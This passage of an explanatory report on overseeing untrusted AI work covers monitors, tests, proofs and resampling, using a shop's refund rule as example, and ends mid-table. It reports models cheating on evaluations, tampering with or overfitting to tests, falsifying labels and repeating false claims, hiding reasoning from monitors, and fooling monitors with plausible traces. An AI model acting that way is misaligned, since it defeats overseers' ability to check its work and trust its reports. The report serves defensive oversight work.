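One weakness of the comparison is that every monitor was an OpenAI model. OpenAI models may share habits of expression that make them easier for these monitors to read, which would raise their scores relative to competitors' models. But the advantage of reasoning over actions appeared across model families, so it probably doesn't depend on those shared habits.

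### The decline

In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 results had given no particular reason to expect reasoning traces to become less useful soon. Guan and colleagues had followed two large training runs and found no lasting fall in monitorability, although they cautioned that two runs were a small sample.

On the same suite, monitors that read only the model's reasoning scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Monitors with the full record generally scored lower on Astra too. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so, which left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, the gap largely closed on several tasks but remained on others. For instance, when a patient's own opinion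 had influenced Astra's diagnosis, the trace might contain what looked like an independent medical argument. Astra also tended to describe a workaround in a coding task as ordinary restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only actions scored higher with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, and part came from mistakes the monitors had made about the older model. The increase didn't make up for the loss, since monitors that saw everything still scored lower with Astra.

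OpenAI says that its findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This is only partly reassuring, because the lower scores on the standard suite came from tests without that instruction. OpenAI also says that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which matters because a monitor has less to catch if the model misbehaves less.

Taylor and colleagues also see monitorability weakening, and they found that some of the properties behind it were declining faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on their findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. The more a model can do without written working, the more of its work falls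 outside the first condition.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write in a trace. *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (Shivam, March 2026) describes an OpenAI-led study in which 13 earlier models followed instructions about the form or content of their reasoning in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. For traces of about a thousand tokens, or word fragments, OpenAI's figure is 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer traces are harder to control, and AISI found that models still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Davies and Bearman point out that a model that can disguise its reasoning may never do so, but an overseer who has to assume the worst can no longer rely on the model being unable to.

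OpenAI has not fully explained the change. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of Astra's traces to any significant degree, and it doubts that architectural changes made the model better at controlling them. The better control came with a greater ability to work without any trace. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models but that its reasoning remains legible and informative. In documentation quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

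It is unclear how well any of these scores predict results in ordinary use. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions that OpenAI examined. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool. If a model behaves differently during tests, its everyday traces could be more or less revealing than the scores suggest. The overseer would know even less about this problem if the models hadn't written down their suspicions.

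### Asking the model

Asking the model whether it followed the rule takes little effort and may well expose a mistake. If the shop asks, "Does your code apply the limit to each item or to the order's total?", a model that merely overlooked the words "per order" has a good chance of noticing the mistake and correcting the loop.

Asking a model about its conduct is much less reliable when it knowingly broke a rule. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI questioned the models after its cheating tests, they identified their conduct and called it wrong less than half the time. The models' reasoning traces didn't make up for this. Some models wrote very little at the step where they cheated, and others considered whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead.

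A model may also stand by an earlier false claim. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had GPT-6 Astra label data in a simulated research task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Apollo also warned that Astra often suspected it was being tested, so the low rate is weak evidence about how it would behave outside tests.

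Follow-up questions can still help if the monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its reply. Guan and colleagues asked models further questions about their work and gave the monitor the reasoning that the models wrote while answering. Monitorability improved substantially in many of their environments. The shop should ask specific questions, keep the reasoning behind each answer, and never count a denial as evidence that the code is sound.

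### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The usual method is to give the monitor the trace and the actions together. A monitor can notice some departures only by comparing the two, such as when the trace contains the sentence "I'll compare the order's total with the limit" but the code compares each item. Reading the trace alone can also cause false alarms. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra relied on permission that the user gave in a later message, which the reasoning-only monitor couldn't see.

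But a plausible explanation can lead a monitor to dismiss a justified suspicion. In a simulated security test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's account of an OpenAI system card. Exame adds that the card doesn't give the number of cases or explain the result. The two models came from the same family and might share blind spots, but that alone wouldn't explain why the monitor did worse with more evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, which is when an overseer has the most to gain from reading it.

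The overseer can keep the explanation away from the actions by using two monitors, one for each kind of evidence, and combining their verdicts. Suppose the action monitor detects 60% of altered work with a false-alarm rate of 4%, and the reasoning monitor detects 70% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Work gets flagged when | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | g-mean² |
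|---|---|---|---|
| The action monitor objects | 60% | 4% | 0.58 |
| The reasoning monitor objects | 70% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Either monitor objects | 88% | 8.8% | 0.80 |
| Both monitors object | 42% | 0.2% | 0.42 |

The 88% in the third row is what remains after subtracting the chance that both monitors miss, 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%. A persuasive trace can't lower the detection rate below the action monitor's 60%, because the reasoning monitor can't cancel the action monitor's flag. Requiring both monitors to flag the work would remove that protection, since a clean trace would then be enough to get the work through. The 88% is optimistic if both monitors tend to miss the same things. At worst, the reasoning monitor already catches everything the action monitor catches, and the combined rate is 70%. Guan and colleagues suggest studying how far monitors with different views make opposite errors. They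 had noticed a few cases in training where text in a model's final response fooled a monitor.

Separate monitors will miss the contradiction between the sentence about the order's total and the per-item loop, because neither monitor sees both. In a third method, a single monitor judges the actions first and then reads the reasoning. It can catch the contradiction, and judging the actions first limits the explanation's influence.

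Forensic laboratories have a procedure of this kind, called *linear sequential unmasking*. An examiner who looks at a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene next to a suspect's clear one may begin to see the suspect's features in the smudge. So the examiner studies the smudged print alone, writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner can revise the notes afterward, but has to record what changed and why.

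For the shop, the monitor could first receive the refund rule, the code and the record of actions, and give a suspicion score with reasons. The shop's software stores that answer so that the monitor can't change it. The monitor then receives the trace and gives a second score. It may raise the score for any reason, but lower it only by pointing to something that somebody can check.

Suppose the record shows that the model edited one of the shop's test orders, and the monitor scores the edit as suspicious. If the trace contains the explanation that the test had the limit as 5,000 pounds instead of 500, the monitor can check the old version. If the explanation is only that shops usually apply such limits to each item, the monitor has nothing to check against the shop's own rule, so it keeps its first score.

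The comparison with forensics isn't perfect, because laboratories often withhold information that has no bearing on the print, such as a suspect's confession, whereas a trace is real evidence about the work and the monitor should see it eventually. AISI's figures of 19% and 51% don't come from a test of this order of reading, so the argument for it relies on the analogy and on the protection that a stored first verdict gives. The monitor also has to do a second reading, and people have to settle the cases where the two scores differ.

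A monitor that starts with the actions does have an advantage as reasoning traces get shorter. If the model writes no reasoning, this monitor can still judge the actions, while one that depends on reasoning has nothing to judge. A judgment based on actions alone is only as good as what they reveal, which for the refund code is three passing tests, each on an order with a single item.

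## Running the work with tests, comparisons and proofs

Running the refund code shows what it does with an order, even if its comments and function names suggest something else. Someone reading the code has to assume that `require_second_approval` holds back the payment, but a tester can submit a 600-pound refund and see whether the money goes out. Running the code also helps find faults that depend on several files. If a tester sends a parcel of two 300-pound items through the whole refund system, both payments go out without a second approval. The tester can see this without knowing that a loop puts each item into its own order.

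A tester learns only about the inputs somebody tried and the results somebody looked at. To run untrusted code, overseers also need a sealed-off copy of the system with invented customers and no access to real money.

### Tests and test oracles

An ordinary test pairs an input with the result that the tester expects:

```
def test_two_items_over_the_limit():
    order = make_order(refunds=[300, 300])
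    assert second_approval_required(order)
```

The last line runs the delivered code and fails if the code doesn't ask for a second approval, which it doesn't.

The *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the result is right. Here it is a person who read the shop's rule, added 300 to 300 and wrote down the answer. An oracle based on the same misreading of the rule as the code will approve the fault. If the untrusted model had written this test with no second approval as the expected answer, the faulty code would pass and the corrected code would fail. The model can safely suggest extra orders to try, but the expected answers should come from someone who worked them out from the rule.

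The oracle also determines which results count. A test that checks only the approval decision will miss any side effects.

An employee can work out the correct refund in seconds, but many programs have no such easy way to find the right answer. For example, nobody knows in advance what a program that forecasts next month's refunds should print. Several of the methods below don't need a list of expected answers.

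### Letting a program choose the inputs

In a *property-based test*, the tester writes a statement that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs that might break it. For the shop:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    order = a random order
    total = the sum of its refunds
    fail if total > 500 and the code asks for no second approval
    fail if total <= 500 and the code asks for one
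```

The generator could give each order one to five items, with each number equally likely, and give each item a random refund between 0 and 1,000 pounds. About 6.4% of these orders would total more than 500 pounds without containing an item above 500, and each of them would expose the fault. Fifty random orders would miss it about 4% of the time, and a hundred about 0.1% of the time, even if the tester never thought of the two-item case.

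Tools for this kind of testing usually simplify a failing input before reporting it. They remove items and round off amounts as long as the failure persists, and might end with an order of one 500-pound item and one 1-pound item. Someone who sees that order next to the rule will probably guess what is wrong.

A property can also cover a series of events. "No payment may take the total refunded on an order above 500 pounds without a second approval" applies to any sequence of requests. Even the corrected refund code breaks this property in the earlier case of separate returns on Monday and Thursday.

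A complete property is almost a second copy of the program, so the tester can misread the rule while writing it. Partial properties, such as "the shop never refunds more than the customer paid", are easier to get right, but the faulty code satisfies this one.

### How much a clean run establishes

Suppose a fault affects a share *q* of inputs and a tester tries *n* inputs at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them miss it with probability

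(1 − q)ⁿ

A thousand tests miss a one-in-a-thousand fault 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

| Inputs affected | Chance that 100 tests miss the fault | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An overseer usually has the opposite problem: the tests have all passed, and the question is how common a fault could still be. The usual answer is the largest *q* that would leave at least a 5% chance of a clean run. For small *q*, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is close to e^(−qn), which equals 0.05 when *qn* is about 3. So after *n* clean tests, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects no more than about

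3 / n

of inputs. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, which for a shop with 50,000 refunds a year still allows 150 wrong decisions.

The rule assumes that the tester draws inputs independently from the same mix that the program will receive in use. After a million tests on one-item orders without a failure, the rule would put the faulty refund code's failure rate at no more than three in a million. That would be correct for one-item orders, but useless to a shop where one order in fifty contains several items that together exceed the limit.

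The shop can come close to meeting the assumption by drawing its tests at random from last year's orders. But the limit counts orders rather than pounds, so a fault confined to a few very large orders could be rare and expensive. A model that deliberately weakens the approval rule may also choose which orders to affect. It makes sense to run a second set of tests on deliberately awkward orders, such as those with many items or totals just above 500 pounds. These tests are more likely to find a fault, but the tester can't include them in the *n* of the rule of three, because the orders don't resemble ordinary business.

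### Comparing the code with a reference version

If the shop has an older refund program that it trusts, it can run the old and new programs on last year's orders and check every order where the results differ. A trusted model could also write a simple version to compare against, and overseers can compare several fresh attempts by the untrusted model in the same way. Nobody has to work out the expected answers, because the reference version supplies them. The comparison misses any mistake that both versions share.

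Researchers have tried this on SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks from real open-source projects. Each task gives an AI agent a project's code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests grade the agent's fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that people screened for quality. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared three agents' passing fixes with the fixes human developers had written for the same problems. The paper's tool, PatchDiff, used a language model to write tests meant to pass on one version and fail on the other. It ran each such test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests with inconsistent results.

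On average, 29.6% of the passing fixes behaved differently from the developer's. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these by hand and found 22 that were certainly wrong. Half of the 22 had passed every test in the project, including many that SWE-bench doesn't run. They estimate from this that about 11% of all passing fixes were wrong. The estimate is probably low for these agents, which are now old, because it counts none of the unclear cases as wrong.

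In 51 of the 77 cases, it was unclear from the problem description which behaviour was right, and only four fixes were certainly correct. The main drawback of comparing versions is that a tool can find disagreements quickly, but somebody then has to decide what the specification requires. The shop would have this problem with the Monday and Thursday returns if its old program treated them as one refund and the new one treated them as two.

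The differences were also more often additions than omissions. In 21 of the 77 cases the agent's fix changed something that the developer's did not, and in four it left out a change the developer had made. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong fixes. A test based only on the requirements could easily miss these additions, as a reader can.

### Changing the input and watching the output

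A tester may know how a change in the input should affect the result, even without a reference version to compare against. A test that checks this is called a *metamorphic test*. For example, the approval decision should be the same whether a customer returns two 300-pound items or one 600-pound item, but the delivered code fails this test.

| Change to the order | Expected effect | Delivered code |
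|---|---|---|
| Split one £600 item into two £300 items | The decision stays the same | Fails |
| List the items in a different sequence | The decision stays the same | Passes |
| Add another item to an order that needs a second approval | The order still needs one | Passes |

The method also works for the forecasting program, even though nobody knows the correct forecast. If every past refund doubles, the forecast should probably double too.

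The table shows that the results depend heavily on which change the tester picks. The tests can also miss a program that is consistently wrong. For example, code that adds up the order correctly but wrongly sets the limit at 5,000 pounds passes all three.

### Testing the tests

Running the delivered code on the shop's three original orders, at 400, 500 and 600 pounds, executes every line. Programmers call this full *coverage*. It is easy to measure and often reassuring, but this code still has a serious fault.

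*Mutation testing* is a better measure. The tester makes copies of a correct program, each with one fault, and runs the tests on them. Each copy is a *mutant*, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail the tests. Suppose the shop makes one mutant of the correct refund code for each of the four kinds of honest mistake listed earlier. With the shop's three orders as tests, only the mutant with the per-item limit passes, so the score is 75%. Adding an order of two 300-pound items raises the score to 100%.

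Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and no test should reject those. The score also depends on which faults the tester thought of, so it isn't a detection rate for the faults a particular model will produce.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used mutants to find out how many fixes pass SWE-bench Verified only because its tests are weak. They distinguish a *coverage gap*, where no test runs part of the changed code, from a *semantic blind spot*, where the tests run the code but would accept a wrong result. For instance, one task in the web framework Django involved giving a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 fixes passed even though they failed to convert other kinds of password to text.

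The method has two stages, one for each weakness. The first traces which lines affect the developer's fix or depend on it, and a model writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run. In the second, a model writes mutants (altered versions) of the developer's fix that are wrong but still pass the tests, and then writes new tests to reject them. The second stage helped more. New tests written without either stage caught at least one wrong fix in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding the first stage raised this to 198, and adding the second raised it to 251.

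Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 passing fixes from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected fixes. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that, like the refund loop, handled the main case but missed others.

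In a later study, *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem but a smaller drop in scores. They made variants of the developers' fixes, and in 77% of the tasks at least one wrong variant passed every test. They then wrote 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks and ran them on fixes from ten leading agents, including two based on Claude 4.5 Opus. The agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The agent that had dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% under Yu and colleagues' tests dropped only to 72.4% under these. Neither result is the true share of correct fixes, because each depends on which faults the new tests could expose and how many correct fixes they wrongly rejected.

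Li and colleagues also looked at why the original tests had accepted wrong variants, using a sample of 77 tasks:

| Reason | Share | How it would look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 55.8% | Every test order has one item |
| Part of the changed code never runs | 19.5% | No test involves returns by parcel |
| The test checks too little of the result | 16.9% | The test sees an approval request but not whether payment waited for it |
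| The test setting is too clean | 7.8% | No test order has an earlier refund on record |

Newer models still have trouble writing tests that avoid these gaps. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for a complete set of tests for each. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, which were versions that each broke one requirement. Tests by Claude Opus 5 rejected 55.5% of the mutants, and tests by GPT-6 Astra rejected 50.1%. Yet about 95% of both models' tests were valid. When the same models wrote the applications, their programs passed about 92% of the reference tests.

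One failure closely resembled the shop's. A specification required a search command to accept several files, and the mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed the fault. Egashira and colleagues attribute such misses to test suites that were too small and lacked important combinations of inputs. Unclear requirements were probably not the cause, because letting Sol run the correct program while it wrote tests hardly changed its mutation score. Pooling the tests of three models raised the score only from 54% to 59%.

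The specifications in that study were also unusually thorough. When the team replaced them with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the applications, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A shop that asks a model to test its refund code against a vague rule is therefore likely to get many tests that would pass even if the code were wrong.

### Tests that reject sound work

Stronger tests can raise false alarms, especially if a tester bases them on one correct program. Suppose the shop's old software displayed "Manager approval needed" and the test looks for those exact words. Code that follows the rule but displays "Second approval required" will fail.

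*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how often the tests in SWE-bench are stricter than the task descriptions. In one example, the task asks an agent to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the task never mentions. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests, and the researchers counted a task as too strict only if both judges did. On tasks with known answers, the pair detected 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as too strict.

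Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed them. This time, 61% passed. Some probably passed only because the new tests were weaker, since 29% of failed fixes also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Still, SWE-bench seems to give agents credit for some bad fixes and deny them credit for some good ones.

Yu and colleagues had found the same fault in their own new tests. They inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with tests tied to details of the developer's fix, and corrected these before reporting their results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, cautions against reading 53 out of 500 as a false-alarm rate, because it counts tasks with a bad test rather than sound fixes that a test rejected.

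Li and colleagues looked for over-strict tests by rewriting each developer's fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or swapping the sides of a comparison. They discarded any test that then failed. This and a further screening by a model removed 23% of their candidates. The shop could do something similar with two or three correct versions of the refund code in different styles. Its tests should accept all of these and reject all four mutants. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies both requirements using 82,579 correct and incorrect fixes for 619 tasks.

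### Keeping tests out of the model's reach

A test loses much of its value if the model can see or change it. A model trained with rewards for passing checks may learn to pass them without doing the task. Many researchers and the US standards agency, NIST, call this *reward hacking*. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists tampering with the test oracle and fitting code to the visible tests among the forms it takes in software work.

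In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Even a model with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if the opportunities are independent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

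The rates depend heavily on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. A shop can't assume that any of these figures is the rate for its refund code. But they show that choosing a well-behaved model greatly reduces cheating, and that no choice of model makes it safe to leave the answers where the model can find them.

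Hidden tests can catch programs that pass the visible tests without meeting the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests used the features in combination, as the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the programs written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, but produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap.

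A model can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because it lacks the skill to combine features, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) says that this pattern is not by itself evidence of cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also found that hidden tests added little to a model judge's ability to identify clear cases of cheating. The cause hardly matters to the shop at first, because it has a reason to reject any code that fails on a hidden order of two 300-pound items.

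Hidden tests have to stay hidden from the agent even while they run. In one version of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents that handle a series of coding requests, researchers graded each piece of work inside the agent's workspace. The agent could see tests left there from earlier requests, and the two models with comparable results did 4 to 5 percentage points better than when they couldn't see them. The visible tests protected existing features and revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. In the second version, the researchers copied the finished work before adding any hidden tests, graded the copy elsewhere and then deleted it.

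The shop can follow the same procedure, and it should also limit what it tells the model about a failure. If the shop reports that an order of two 300-pound items failed, the model can fix that order alone, and the test is no longer hidden. The shop could instead quote the words "per order" from the rule, let the model try again, and then test with new orders of several items.

Test writers can overfit too. If they know that a mutant ignores the second item in an order, they may write a test for the second item and forget the third. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) avoids this by hiding the mutants from the test writer. The tests still have to reject every mutant, so the writer has to work from the requirements.

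### Proving that the code follows the rule

A formal proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody thought to try. The overseer also doesn't need to keep anything secret, and can show the untrusted model exactly what to prove and leave it the hard work of finding a proof. A *proof checker*, a program that verifies each step, will reject an invalid proof regardless of who wrote it.

For the refund code, the statement to prove is:

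for every order, the code requires a second approval if and only if the refunds total more than £500

The model can't prove this about the delivered code, since an order of two 300-pound items refutes it. But the model might offer proofs of different statements:

| Statement | Is it true of the delivered code? |
|---|---|
| The code requires a second approval if and only if the total exceeds £500 | No |
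| The code requires a second approval whenever an item exceeds £500 | Yes |
| The code never requires a second approval when the total is £500 or less | Yes, if no refund is negative |

A report that the checker had verified the last two statements would be accurate and would sound impressive. Given a proof, the overseer has to judge the statement instead of the code. This is usually progress, because one line is much easier to read than a program, and the overseer can ask whether code could satisfy the statement and still break the shop's rule. Mutants also help here. If the statement is also true of a mutant that applies the limit to each item, the statement is too weak.

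The proof also depends on its assumptions, such as the one about negative refunds. A correct proof about `approvals.py` would not prevent the fault in `returns.py`, because each single-item order follows the rule. To rule out that fault, the overseer would need to prove a statement about all the money paid out on a customer's purchase, which requires a precise description of the payment system and its records. That description can take longer to write than the refund code, so proof makes most sense for small pieces of software with serious consequences. Nobody can turn an instruction such as "handle large refunds carefully" into a mathematical statement to prove without first deciding what it means.

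### Working cases through a written procedure

Nobody can execute the shop's staff procedure on a computer, but people can follow it. One person reads the rule and writes down the right answer for a list of imaginary refunds. A second person, who hasn't seen the rule, applies the procedure to the same list as literally as possible:

| Refund | Answer from the rule | Answer from the procedure |
|---|---|---|
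| One item at £500 | No second approval | No second approval |
| One item at £501 | Second approval | Second approval |
| Two items at £300 | Second approval | No second approval |
| £300 on Monday and £300 on Thursday, same order | Second approval, if "per order" covers both days | No second approval |

The third row exposes the fault. The fourth also reveals a question for the shop to settle about its own rule.

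The second person should not know the rule, because staff who remember it may apply it from habit. A trusted model can take this role cheaply if the overseer gives it only the procedure. It may also fill gaps with what shops usually do, so it should cite the sentence that supports each answer. If two people or models follow the procedure carefully and reach different answers, the procedure is ambiguous, which is worth knowing even if one of them happened to be right.

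Several of the methods for code also work here. The overseer can split a £600 item in two and see whether the answer changes, or run last year's procedure on the same cases. The overseer can also use mutation, changing "above £500" to "above £5,000" in a copy and checking that at least one case comes out differently. A contract needs cases built around events, such as a late delivery or a customer who cancels halfway. If a report contains calculations, someone can repeat them from the original data.

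People can work through far fewer cases than a computer can. If a dozen random cases all come out right, the procedure could still be wrong in up to about 22% of cases, by the exact 95% confidence bound that the rule of three approximates. The overseer therefore has to choose cases where a plausible misreading would change the answer, which is hard to do for a misreading they haven't thought of.

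## Sampling a suspicious step again

An overseer who can't think of a misreading to test for can ask the model to do the same work again, which is called *resampling*. It works because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different work. Suppose the shop requests the refund code five more times and gets four programs that apply the refund limit to the order's total and one that applies it to each item. The shop then knows that someone needs to check what the limit applies to, even if nobody there had thought of an order of two £300 items.

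### The procedure

Resampling every step would multiply the computation needed, so the overseer first decides which steps to repeat. It has good reason to repeat steps that a monitor rates as highly suspicious and steps where a mistake would do serious damage, such as code that releases money. The overseer should also repeat a few steps at random, because the monitor will give some departures from the task a low score.

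The fresh attempts have to start before the point where the work may have gone wrong. If the model's notes already contain the plan "check each item against £500", every continuation of those notes will probably contain the per-item loop. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured a similar effect in long factual answers from small open models. Fresh answers disagreed 28% to 34% less for a false claim that directly followed another than for the first false claim in the run. The shop should therefore discard the notes and start again from its rule. It should also undo any changes the first attempt made to files or databases, so that those changes can't influence later attempts.

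The overseer then groups the answers by what they mean or do, and chooses between three responses:

- Accept the original if nearly all the fresh answers agree with it and the other checks find nothing wrong.
- Replace it if the fresh answers agree with one another but not with the original, and the specification supports them.
- Escalate to a person if the answers are split or the specification doesn't settle the difference.

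Replacing the original answer with whichever one the monitor rates least suspicious is risky because, over many steps, this favours departures from the task that the monitor tends to miss.

*IRIS* (2026), a physics paper on AI agents that study how materials change structure, tests a simple version of this rule on 53 cases. A model answers each case ten times, and the system applies a fix only if at least *k* of the ten answers choose it. Raising *k* can only reduce the number of harmful fixes, but the system can then settle fewer cases without a person. If each answer has an 80% chance of being sound, all ten will be sound only 11% of the time, and at least eight will be sound 68% of the time.

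### Grouping answers by meaning or behaviour

Two text answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. A model can sort the answers by comparing each new one with one member of each existing group and starting a new group if none matches.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this method and included the question in each comparison, because the word "Paris" entails very little by itself but, as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Their grouping was sometimes too strict. For a question about when a television service had launched, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which produced a false alarm.

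Longer documents are harder to compare, because two correct versions of the staff procedure may cover the same points in a different order. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked those questions afresh. The shop could give the model its rule and ask several times, "Which amount should staff compare with £500?"

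The method in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) asks a model for *n* programs and *m* test inputs, runs every program on every input, and groups the programs whose outputs all match. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the programs, it returns a program from that group. Otherwise it returns nothing. Ten programs and 20 inputs require 30 requests to the model and 200 program runs, which are usually quick.

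The groups are only as good as the test inputs: one-item orders would put the faulty and correct refund programs into the same group.

When running the code is impractical, a model can judge whether two programs would behave alike. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool for detecting entailment in ordinary prose was nearly useless for this, because it put every sampled program into one group on more than 80% of the Python and SQL tasks. A general-purpose model did much better when asked directly whether two programs would give the same outputs. It rarely grouped programs that behaved differently, but it separated 10% to 18% of the Python programs that had behaved identically in tests. Some of those separations may have been right, since the tests could have missed real differences. But if a judge wrongly separates 10% of programs, and these errors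 are independent, five equivalent programs will appear to disagree about 41% of the time. Bouchard and colleagues also prefer running the code when good tests and a safe place to run it are available.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues summarise the groups in a single number called *semantic entropy*. In its simplest form, *P(C)* is the share of answers that fall into group *C*, and

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

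where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is zero when every answer has the same meaning, and ln *n* when *n* answers have *n* different meanings.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a small example. A model answers the question "What is the capital of Canada?" four times, with "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Two answers mean Toronto, so the groups have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and

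SE = ½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ¼ ln 4 ≈ 1.04

Counting the four wordings as four different answers would give an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The capital is Ottawa, so all four answers are wrong, and replacing the original with the most common answer would not correct the error. The high entropy is a reason to distrust all four.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and tested whether low entropy predicted correct answers. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. On Python code, Bouchard and colleagues' version reached 0.83 to 0.86.

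For ten fresh refund programs, the formula gives:

| Limit applied to the order's total | Limit applied to each item | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 programs | 0 programs | 0 |
| 8 programs | 2 programs | 0.50 |
| 5 programs | 5 programs | 0.69 |
| 0 programs | 10 programs | 0 |

Ten faulty programs get the same score as ten correct ones.

### Disagreement among programs and agents

Disagreement between programs can be stronger evidence than disagreement between sentences. If a task has only one right result for each input and two programs give different results, at least one is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Let *E* be the chance that a sampled program gives the wrong result on a random input, and *I* the chance that two sampled programs disagree. They can disagree only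 if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, so

I ≤ 2E

If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's programs must be wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average. The bound doesn't show which program is wrong, and it gives no upper limit on the error.

Valentin and colleagues tested the idea on 426 short Python tasks with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They counted a faulty task as detected if its sampled programs disagreed on any generated input:

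| Programs per task | Faulty tasks detected | Cost for all 426 tasks |
|---|---|---|
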